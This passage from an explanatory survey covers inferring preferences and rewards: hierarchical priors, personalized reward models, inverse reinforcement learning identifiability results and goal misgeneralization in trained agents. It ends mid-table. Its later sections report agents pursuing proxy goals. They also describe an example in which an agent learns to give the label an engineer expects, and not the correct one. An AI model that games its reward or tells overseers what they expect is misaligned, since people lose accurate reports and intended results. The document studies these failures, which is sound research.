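r(person, answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + … + w_Kφ_K(answer)

The functions φ score features such as brevity or formality and are the same for everyone, while each person has their own weights w. The system in *FaST* (2025) learns only these weights about each person, from their answers to a questionnaire. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), Lee, Kweon and colleagues infer a probability distribution over a person's tastes, which narrows as more comparisons come in. The weights in their model cannot be negative, so someone who dislikes formality needs a separate function that rewards informality. The system therefore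 also has to learn from the population which directions a preference can take.

Barreto and colleagues also analysed how much data such a system needs. If the number of raters is fixed, their bound on the error never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person. This is compatible with the finding that two marbles per bag are best, because the two results concern different problems. The bound limits how far a given model's error on the sample may be from its error in the whole population. Learning how consistent people are requires at least two answers from some of them.

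The gains from personalization have been small when each person supplies little data. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) treated each user as a task, much as Xu and colleagues treated each goal. They tested this on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, with about six per user. For new users, their method predicted 64.9% of preferences correctly, compared with 64.2% for one reward function shared by everyone. Most of the other personalized methods they tried did no better than the shared function.

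### People unlike the population

A prior learned from other people slows learning about anyone who differs from them. Suppose past clients each accepted about one in ten trips with a change and hardly differed from one another, so that β is 0.1 and α is 20. A new client likes to stop in towns along the way and accepts every trip with a change. After five acceptances in a row, the formula gives only a 28% probability that the client will accept the next one, and it takes 16 to reach 50%. With a vaguer prior (β = 0.5, α = 1), the probability would be 92% after five.

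The stronger prior is still better on average if new clients are random draws from the same population, because it makes far fewer mistakes about typical clients. This doesn't help the client who likes stops, and if the assistant no longer offers trips with a change because it expects a refusal, the 16 acceptances will never happen.

Market researchers have long used hierarchical models to estimate individual tastes from short purchase histories. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared the standard method with a neural network trained in advance on artificial data. The network predicted yogurt purchases better, especially for people with 10 to 40 recorded purchases. Liu and Zhang attribute this to the standard method pulling its estimates toward the population average, which distorts the estimates for unusual consumers most in that range.

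It is harder to tell how poorly personalized language models work for unusual people. Cai and colleagues report an accuracy of 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of new users, well below the 50% expected from guessing, but each user had only about three test conversations. If the method were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test comparisons, chance alone would lower the accuracy for the worst tenth to about 37%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the method fails a particular group.

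One remedy is to let the population contain several types of people. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to sort categories into kinds, each with its own α and β, without fixing the number of kinds in advance. From two examples each of two kinds of solid object and two substances, it learned that solid things are named by shape and substances by material. A travel agent could separate commuters from tourists in the same way. The model always leaves some probability that a new case is the first of its kind. With their settings, this probability is about 0.5% after 100 cases, which is small, but evidence can raise it.

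If the shared features leave out something a person cares about, no choice of weights will make up for it. A client who is afraid of tunnels may seem erratic to an assistant that compares trips only by price, directness and comfort, and the assistant will not learn the reason from more bookings.

### Do sequence models learn the overhypothesis or remember the cases?

Language models learn by predicting the next word, a procedure that doesn't explicitly separate levels of knowledge. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models acquire a shape bias. The models were trained on sentences about invented objects, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each noun always appeared with the same shape word, while the colour and texture words varied.

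When the models chose between two shape words, they were right 100% of the time for the 32 nouns in the training text and about 51% of the time for new nouns. Cacioli concludes that they had memorized examples without learning the overhypothesis that every noun goes with one shape. But the test gave no examples of the new nouns. Even a learner who knew the overhypothesis could not tell which shape goes with a new noun like "zull", and would also score about 50%.

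In a second, more informative test, Cacioli first showed the models a sentence about a zull, then asked about zulls again. The correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among the possible words. But it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a recent word, whatever the noun. Given the same training text, Kemp and colleagues' model inferred an α of about 0.005. With ten equally common shape words, it would then assign the zull's shape a probability above 99% after one example.

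The result may not extend beyond this setup. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 25.6 million parameters, and the sentences followed a few fixed patterns. The new nouns had also never appeared in training, so the models represented them almost identically.

Other experiments show that sequence models can learn a general prior if they see enough different cases. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of balls, each sequence drawn from one urn in a fixed collection. A model can predict the next ball by memorizing the urns and working out which one the sequence comes from. It can also use a more general strategy, which is to count the balls so far and apply a formula like the one for marbles. This also works for new urns. With few urns in the collection, the models' predictions matched the memorizing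 strategy, and with many they matched the general one. At intermediate numbers, models often began closer to the general strategy and shifted to memorizing after longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain that the general strategy is simpler, but memorizing fits the training data better, and this advantage matters more as training continues.

For preferences, the first strategy would mean treating every new client as a copy of an earlier one. An assistant trained on ten clients might do this and predict quite well until an eleventh wanted something none of the ten did. Cacioli's 32 nouns may have been too few to favour the general strategy, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

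### What justifies the top level

A hierarchical learner still starts with a prior that it did not learn. In *Learning Overhypotheses*, an earlier version of their work, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2006) say that learning an overhypothesis amounts to learning a prior, but that the modeller must still supply the highest-level prior. They hope to add levels until the top one is simple enough that nobody would object to it. They acknowledge in the later paper that overhypotheses do not come "out of thin air".

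Moving the unlearned prior to a higher level makes its exact content less important. Suppose half of all marbles are black, and a learner considers only two possibilities, uniform bags (α = 0.1) and mixed bags (α = 10), starting with odds of 1,000 to 1 against uniform bags. Each pair of matching marbles from a new bag multiplies the odds in favour of uniform bags by 0.955/0.545, or 1.75. After 20 such pairs, the odds are about 73 to 1 in favour. Learners who disagree strongly at the start can therefore end up agreeing, unless one of them gave uniform bags zero probability.

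But the calculation treats the old bags as evidence about the new one only because it assumes that all the bags have the same α and β. Ebtekar and colleagues' proof implies that the old bags cannot justify that assumption. Goodman's puzzle also returns at the higher level, because "bags are uniform if someone opens them before April and mixed otherwise" fits every bag opened in March as well as "bags are uniform" does. A fourth level could give the statement about April a low prior, but that prior would need a justification too.

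Still, people can often judge whether it is reasonable to assume the cases are alike. If the agent's thousand past clients were all commuters and the next one comes from a holiday company, there is an obvious reason to doubt that the new client is like the others. That reason comes from knowing how the clients reached the agency, which the agent could not learn from another thousand commuters' bookings.

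## What choices cannot reveal without a theory of the chooser

The learners in the previous sections mostly assume that travellers want the trips they accept, apart from an occasional slip. But people also book direct trains out of habit, because they misread the timetable, or because they wrongly believe that connections always fail. How much we can learn from a booking depends on how the traveller's wants led to it, and a choice model is an assumption about that process. Without one, we cannot determine what a traveller wants, even from a complete record of what they would do in every situation.

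### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Both usually describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (where the traveller is), actions (which train to take), the probabilities of where each action leads, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what a person does in every state, and the value V(s) of a state s is the total discounted reward the person can expect from there on.

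Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The simplest case is a reward that never varies. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. As lecture slides by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive, an action a₁ is then optimal in state s if, for every other action a,

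Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over the states s′ that could come next. If every state has the same reward c, then every state has the same value, c/(1 − γ), and the two sides are always equal. Every policy is therefore optimal for a traveller who doesn't care about anything, including the policy of always booking direct trains. Ng and Russell's remedy was to look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour does better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. That is an inductive bias, since the constant reward fits the observations just as well.

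A different choice model can rule out the constant reward. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, extends Lucas and colleagues' formula for toy choices to choices with later consequences:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Under this model, an indifferent traveller would take every train equally often, so a long run of direct trains is evidence against indifference, which it would not be if we assumed perfect rationality.

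### Rewards that cancel out

Even a correct choice model leaves some ambiguity about what the chooser values. Suppose a traveller can take an express from home to the destination, or a slow train to a junction and a connecting train from there. The express is worth 3 points and the other two trains are worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two-train trip is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points, so the traveller prefers the express.

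Now give each place a "potential" Φ, which can be any number, and change the reward for each step from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. If the junction has a potential of 10 and the other two places have 0, the rewards become:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Express, home to destination | 3 | 3 |
| Slow train, home to junction | 1 | 10 |
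| Connecting train, junction to destination | 1 | −9 |
| Whole trip with a change | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 10 + 0.9 × (−9) = 1.9 |

The shaped reward suggests someone who loves the slow train and hates the connection, but it leads to exactly the same choices because the traveller gains reward on reaching the junction and loses the same amount on leaving it.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of route choice models, points out that adding a constant to every step is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. If we add 5 points per train here, the express is worth 8 and the trip with a change is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4, so the traveller should now change trains.

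A further ambiguity arises when an action has uncertain results. Suppose a coach is on time half the time. Its average value is 1 point whether arriving on time is worth 4 points and arriving late −2, or the other way round, and only the average affects the decision to take the coach. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change in reward S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states.

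### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains when a learner has unlimited data of a given kind. If several reward functions still fit that data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect chooser | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour of a chooser who makes mistakes | Potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes |
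| Exact scores for whole trips | Shaping with zero potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of whole trips, with mistakes | Shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of whole trips, without mistakes | At least the above, and the scale of the rewards |
| Comparisons of any parts of trips, with mistakes | Only rewards for impossible steps |
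| Comparisons of any parts of trips, without mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards and rewards for impossible steps |

Comparisons are more informative when the chooser sometimes makes mistakes. If the traveller picks a direct trip over one with a change 73% of the time, the formula implies a difference of 1/β points between them. At 88%, the difference is twice as large. If the traveller never made mistakes, the choices would reveal only which trip they prefer, not by how much. But this advantage depends on people making mistakes at exactly the rates the formula predicts, and on the learner seeing each comparison often enough to measure those rates.

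Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. By this standard, most of the sources in the table are good enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they may show that the traveller prefers an on-time express to a slow train, and a slow train to a delayed express, but not how likely a delay must be before the slow train is the better choice.

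If a chooser makes Boltzmann-type mistakes, the learner can recover the correct ranking of all policies, not just the best one. A perfect chooser reveals less, because a traveller who always takes the express gives the assistant no evidence about whether the coach or the trip with a change comes second.

### When the timetable changes

These guarantees hold only in the environment where the learner gathered its data. The traveller's old bookings fit two rewards equally well. In the first, arriving on time is worth 4 points. In the second, arriving late is worth 4 points and arriving on time is worth −2. Suppose the coach company improves and is now always on time. The traveller should then switch from the express to the coach under the first reward, but stay with the express under the second.

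Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour in one environment can rank policies wrongly in another, however small the change between them. They measure how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the largest possible difference). For every true reward function, another fits the behaviour perfectly in the old environment but is at distance 1 from the true one in the new environment. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor and sometimes slides diagonally. Two reward functions both favour moving right there, but on a dry floor one favours right and the other left.

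Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor, provided the reward can depend on where each step leads. But if the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the shaped trip with a change is worth 10 + 0.7 × (−9) = 3.7 points, more than the express, while under the original rewards it is worth only 1.7. Skalse and Abate show that any difference in discount factors can change which policy is best, because a large enough potential can magnify the effect of that difference.

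Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action would rule out redistribution, because taking the coach would then be worth the same whether or not it is late. But potential shaping alone can still make an assistant choose badly when the routes change. Suppose the slow train starts running through to the destination without a change. An assistant that learned the shaped rewards still credits the slow train with 10 points, and the traveller no longer has to take the connection that subtracted 9 points. The assistant therefore books the slow train, which is really worth 1 point, instead of the express.

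Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. If the assistant fixes the connecting train at 0, the only possible value for the slow train is 1.9. But this traveller values both trains at 1 point, so once the slow train runs through without a connection, the assistant will wrongly prefer it to a bus worth 1.5. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that normalizations of this general kind are needed because behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a potential. They make the answer unique, but the answer is correct only if the assumption behind them is correct.

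The same is true of any preference among the reward functions that fit. Skalse and Abate give a short proof. If two possible true rewards produce identical data, a learner must give the same answer for both, so if the two rewards call for different decisions, the answer is wrong for at least one of them. But a learner that favours, for instance, rewards with few non-zero entries will usually do well if people's rewards are usually of this kind and the rewards of this kind that fit the data agree on what to do.

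Alternatively, the learner can observe the same person in several environments. Suppose the coach is on time 50% of the time on one line and 90% on another, and the traveller's mistakes reveal that taking it is worth 1 point on the first and 3.4 on the second, on a scale where the express is worth 3. If x is the value of arriving on time and y the value of arriving late, then

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 3.4

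so x = 4 and y = −2, and the assistant can now predict what the traveller will do at any level of punctuality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof of a general condition. If the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent, which roughly means that none is a mixture of the others, then what the learner infers is guaranteed to carry over to new environments, even if it does not fully identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose own theorem comes next, describe an earlier result by Amin and Singh, who showed that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics leaves open only the scale of the reward and an added constant. The extra premises are that the traveller wants the same things in each environment, and that the learner knows how the traveller chooses in each.

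Recent work has mostly extended the negative results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the ambiguity from potential shaping also exists when there are infinitely many states and actions, as with continuous departure times. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a leader and a follower, such as a railway that sets fares and a traveller who responds to them. If the learner sees only one fixed pair of strategies, it may be unable to recover the follower's exact reward. It may not even find a reward that predicts the follower's best response to other strategies, such as a different set of fares.

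### A lover and a hater of direct trains

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's policy results from a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.
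2. An observer sees only the policy, so every pair (p, R) that produces this policy fits the observations equally well.
3. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. One that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy will do.
4. If a pair fits, so does its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.
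5. Preferring simpler pairs does not solve the problem, because some badly wrong pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.

Suppose the traveller always books direct trains. Here are four accounts that fit:

| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses | What would serve the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trips | Always picks the best trip | Direct trips |
| Trips with a change | Always picks the worst trip, believing it the best | Trips with a change |
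| Nothing in particular | Books direct trips out of habit | Any trip |
| To do, in each situation, exactly what they already do | Always does what they want most at that moment | Whatever they would have booked anyway |

A traveller who loves direct trains and chooses rationally books the same trips as one who hates them and always chooses what they want least. This holds on every line, at every price and under every timetable, so observing the traveller in more environments does not distinguish between the two, although it does distinguish between rewards when the planner is known, as it did with the coach. The last account also fits any behaviour, because it treats every mistake, such as pressing the wrong button, as a wish.

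Without further assumptions, an assistant has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy an agent follows, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. If the only options are a direct journey and one with a change, an assistant can keep its worst-case expected loss to that half by flipping a coin. Any other strategy does worse if the traveller wants the option it books less often.

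### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Running a planner on a reward function to produce a policy takes only a few extra instructions, so no planner-reward pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy. A few instructions are also enough to turn a description of the policy into the pair for the habitual traveller or the pair for someone who wants exactly what they do, so these pairs must be close to the simplest possible. Changing a pair into its opposite takes two negations, so the hater's pair is about as simple as the lover's.

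Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability with every extra bit, so a difference of only ten bits would favour one pair over another by a factor of 1,024. The lover and the hater may therefore differ in probability, but the theorem shows that simplicity alone does not guarantee that the difference will be large or that it will favour the right pair. In a programming language where "pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are equally short, the two might have exactly the same probability. Choosing a language that favours the correct pair would require already knowing which pair is correct.

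Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pairs. It would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support the conjecture by pointing out that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple theory of human rationality. If the conjecture is false, the correct pair may also be among the simplest, but its opposite would be too.

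People dismiss the perfectly mistaken hater because of what they know about other people, not because the hater is complicated. Milder versions of the problem are realistic. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a direct train and a route with several stops that is slightly faster unless the traveller misses a connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, while someone who knows they sometimes make mistakes takes the direct train to be safe. An assistant that assumes perfect planning would conclude that the cautious traveller likes direct trains. One that allows for caution might conclude that the traveller mainly wants to arrive early, and would then recommend the faster route if someone were there to help with the connections.

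### What each way out assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot establish. Assuming that the traveller takes preferred trains more often than dispreferred ones excludes the hater, but not the traveller who books out of habit. People must already rely on such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Such disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants a complete theory of rationality, but a much smaller one for a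 booking assistant, which can infer much of what a traveller wants from assumptions that nearly everyone shares.

Researchers can also write particular biases into the choice model. Suppose the traveller intends to catch an early train but oversleeps nine times out of ten. If the model allows only occasional, Boltzmann-type mistakes, the learner will infer a strong preference for later trains. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, built models that infer preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning or giving extra weight to the immediate future. If the traveller behaves differently the night before, for example by setting three alarms, researchers can use such a model to identify the oversleeping as a mistake. This approach also assumes that the modeller has included the person's actual bias.

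A learner might instead discover the biases from tasks where the reward is already known. It could pay the traveller to find the fastest route in a game, record the mistakes, and expect similar ones in real bookings. This assumes that the traveller wants the prize and that people make the same mistakes in the game as on real trips. The first assumption is easy to overlook, but if the prize is too small to bother about, the learner could mistake a lack of effort for a lack of skill. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried learning the choice model and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that the approach faced significant practical challenges.

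Asking the traveller doesn't solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. Someone who hates direct trains but is mistaken about everything would say "I love direct trains" as well as book them. Speech helps only if we assume that what people say about their preferences tends to be true, which requires them to be sincere and to know their own minds reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own judgments can settle the matter, because even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. That is a good reason not to take every answer literally, but it hardly justifies ignoring a traveller who has said the same thing for years.

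The remaining option is to look at how the person arrives at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his confident bet. Two opposite goals could explain the call. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But someone reading the code would have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

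### How wrong a choice model can be

No choice model describes people exactly, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate worked out which kinds of this error, called *misspecification*, are safe for the standard models. Which kinds are safe depends on what the inferred reward will be used for.

If the assistant only needs to know the best option, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer for anyone who takes each option at least occasionally and the best one most often, even if their mistakes do not follow the formula at all. For example, it correctly identifies the best train for a traveller who takes that train 60% of the time, regardless of how much better it is than the others. It fails for the traveller who oversleeps nine times out of ten, because the most frequent choice is not the best one.

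If the assistant needs the correct ranking of all policies, the model can have the wrong value of β but must otherwise be correct. The model of perfect rationality must be entirely correct, since it assumes that whatever the person does is optimal for some reward.

Errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead are more serious. With even a tiny error of either kind, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, on Skalse and Abate's scale from 0 to 1. An error about where actions lead includes any mismatch between what the traveller believes and what the learner assumes the traveller believes. Suppose a traveller avoids the coach because they mistakenly believe it is always late. An assistant that knows the coach is usually on time, and assumes the traveller knows this too, will infer that the traveller dislikes coaches. *Learning Sequential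 Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints in this way when the model leaves them out. An assistant that is wrong about the search results, as in the earlier filter example, can make the same kind of error. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options were available can be catastrophic.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no choice model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, even if the error in the observed behaviour is tiny. This is less serious than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. A traveller who takes the direct train 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, which puts them at distance 1 on Skalse and Abate's scale. The scale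 measures losses relative to how much the person stands to gain or lose in total. For these travellers that is very little, so booking either of them the wrong train would hardly matter.

That qualification does not apply to the results about discounting and beliefs, but they too are guarantees about the worst case. They show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, not that a learner with a sensible prior will choose it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper in the same line of work, describes reducing the error either by adding more detail about human behaviour by hand or by learning the choice model from data. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong choice models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. An assistant that knows its traveller oversleeps,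 worries about connections and distrusts the coach can therefore learn far more from the same bookings than one that assumes every booking was a considered choice.

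## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents

The learners in the previous sections had to infer a reward function from a person's choices. In reinforcement learning, the designers write the reward function themselves, let a neural network try actions, and adjust the network to make rewarded actions more likely. The network still has to generalize from examples, because it receives only the reward function's values in the situations that come up during training.

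Suppose designers train a booking assistant on the traveller's old route, where direct trains are always the cheapest, and give it one point for every direct trip it books. An assistant that looks for low fares also earns every point. Price is a proxy feature, meaning that it matched the intended feature in training but can differ from it elsewhere. A route where direct trains are expensive is a distinguishing situation, because the two goals lead to different bookings. If training includes no such route, the rewards cannot show which goal the designers intended, and which one the assistant learns depends on the network's inductive bias.

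### When training cannot rule out the wrong goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a proof. They compare the intended reward function U with another one, Ũ, using two definitions:

- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. They call this goal-environment ambiguity.
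- Ũ diverges substantially from U if, in some condition, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U.

If both hold, and training may produce any agent that behaves optimally in all the training conditions, then by their Lemma 1 training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. In the training conditions this agent is also optimal for U, because the optimal policies are the same, so training may produce it. In the condition where the two reward functions diverge, it competently pursues Ũ and does very badly by U.

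The lemma depends mostly on the assumption that training may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. This describes a learner with no inductive bias among such agents, or one whose bias the developers do not know. The lemma therefore resembles the earlier count of the 256 rules, in which the surviving rules split evenly on every unseen trip. It shows that the wrong goal is possible but does not give its probability, and it would not apply to designers who knew that their kind of network learns directness before price.

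The lemma also requires the two sets of optimal policies to match exactly. They would differ if the cheapest train on just one training route involved a change, but experiments show that agents can learn a proxy even when it sometimes fails in training.

Friedl and colleagues mainly study whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In one of their examples, an agent labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer checks the labels. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different labels on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, giving the engineer's label earns more reward than giving the correct one.

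### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated the problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning with neural networks. In one of their games, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

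The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but it needed more variety in the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often, and randomizing its position in more levels reduced the failures further.

Three other tasks produced different kinds of proxy:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
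- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

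Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that come up more often. Keys come up more often, because the agent has to pick one up before each reward. Occasionally the agent got distracted by the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them.

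A proxy can also be another agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that was also present. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

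### Predicting which feature an agent will pursue

These demonstrations show that agents can learn a proxy, but they don't show which proxy to expect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the proxy from an agent's training history. They trained agents to reach an object in small random mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving twelve possible goals. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and copies of them then learned a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. Brown and Young tested every agent 100 times in each of 276 new environments. Each environment contained a different pair of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

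Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between two objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, much like a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

The agents usually generalized by shape more than by colour, seemingly the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. But the preference depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. A single test with one gem and one line is therefore weak evidence about colour and shape in general. The two studies also used different networks. Black was the weakest feature, probably because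 the maze walls were black too.

Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the second goal's new feature. By the definition of inductive bias used here, the first stage of training is part of the bias an agent brings to the second.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that gives every object a value v, where doing nothing has a value of 0. If there is only one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)). Simulated training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, about 1.43 with their fitted numbers, and changes the value of any other object by

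(1.43 − v(goal)) × K(other, goal) / K(goal, goal)

where v(goal) is the goal's value before this stage of training. K measures how similar two objects are to this kind of network, and it gives more weight to features that the network picks up easily. The weight is 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black.

The first factor in the formula explains why old goals get in the way of new ones. An agent that has learned to reach red diamonds already gives a red cross a value of about −0.04, because it is red. Without that training, the value would be about −1.38. Training on the red cross then has only about half as far to raise the value, so it teaches the agent much less about crosses. The fitted model makes the following predictions for a blue cross, which none of these agents saw in training:

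| Training | Chance of reaching a blue cross when it is the only object |
|---|---|
| Red cross | 64% |
| Red diamond | 15% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 31% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 55% |

The last two agents trained on the same two goals, but the one that learned about crosses first is much more likely to go to the blue cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

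To test the model, Brown and Young trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained a worthless object, for a total of 298. The model describes all of them with 57 fitted numbers. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs with a clear difference, or in 79.0% when runs in which the agent reached neither object were excluded. Brown and Young calculated these percentages on the same data they used to fit the model, but its average error was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting (0.153, compared with 0.151), so chance probably explains little of the fit. Guessing gives an average error of 0.368, and fitting scores separately to each agent still gives an error of 0.092.

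They also tried simpler versions of the model. One that used only the last training goal had an error of 0.207 on unseen agents, so the earlier goal matters. One that used both goals but ignored their order had an error of 0.155, almost as low as the full model's. The order makes a large difference for some pairs of goals, as in the table, but explains little of the variation overall.

This is direct evidence about an inductive bias. Brown and Young obtained it much as a travel agent learns what to expect from new clients, by observing hundreds of similar cases and working out what varies between them. They also knew in advance which features to describe the objects by, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features a booking assistant might learn to pursue. The study trained each agent only once and used one type of maze and one network design, so a designer with a different kind of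 network could not assume that crosses are still easier to learn than diamonds.

### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

If designers cannot write down the reward function, they can train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two pieces of behaviour a person would prefer. An agent then trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model can also learn a proxy for what the person prefers, before the agent starts training. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on features that were merely correlated with the right ones in training, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes reward confusion as the same problem in a learned reward.

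*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with three simulated robots. The preferences came from a known reward function instead of people, so the researchers could check what each reward model had missed. They trained each model on 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | New comparisons the reward model got right | Robot's success rate after training on the learned reward | After training on the true reward |
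|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
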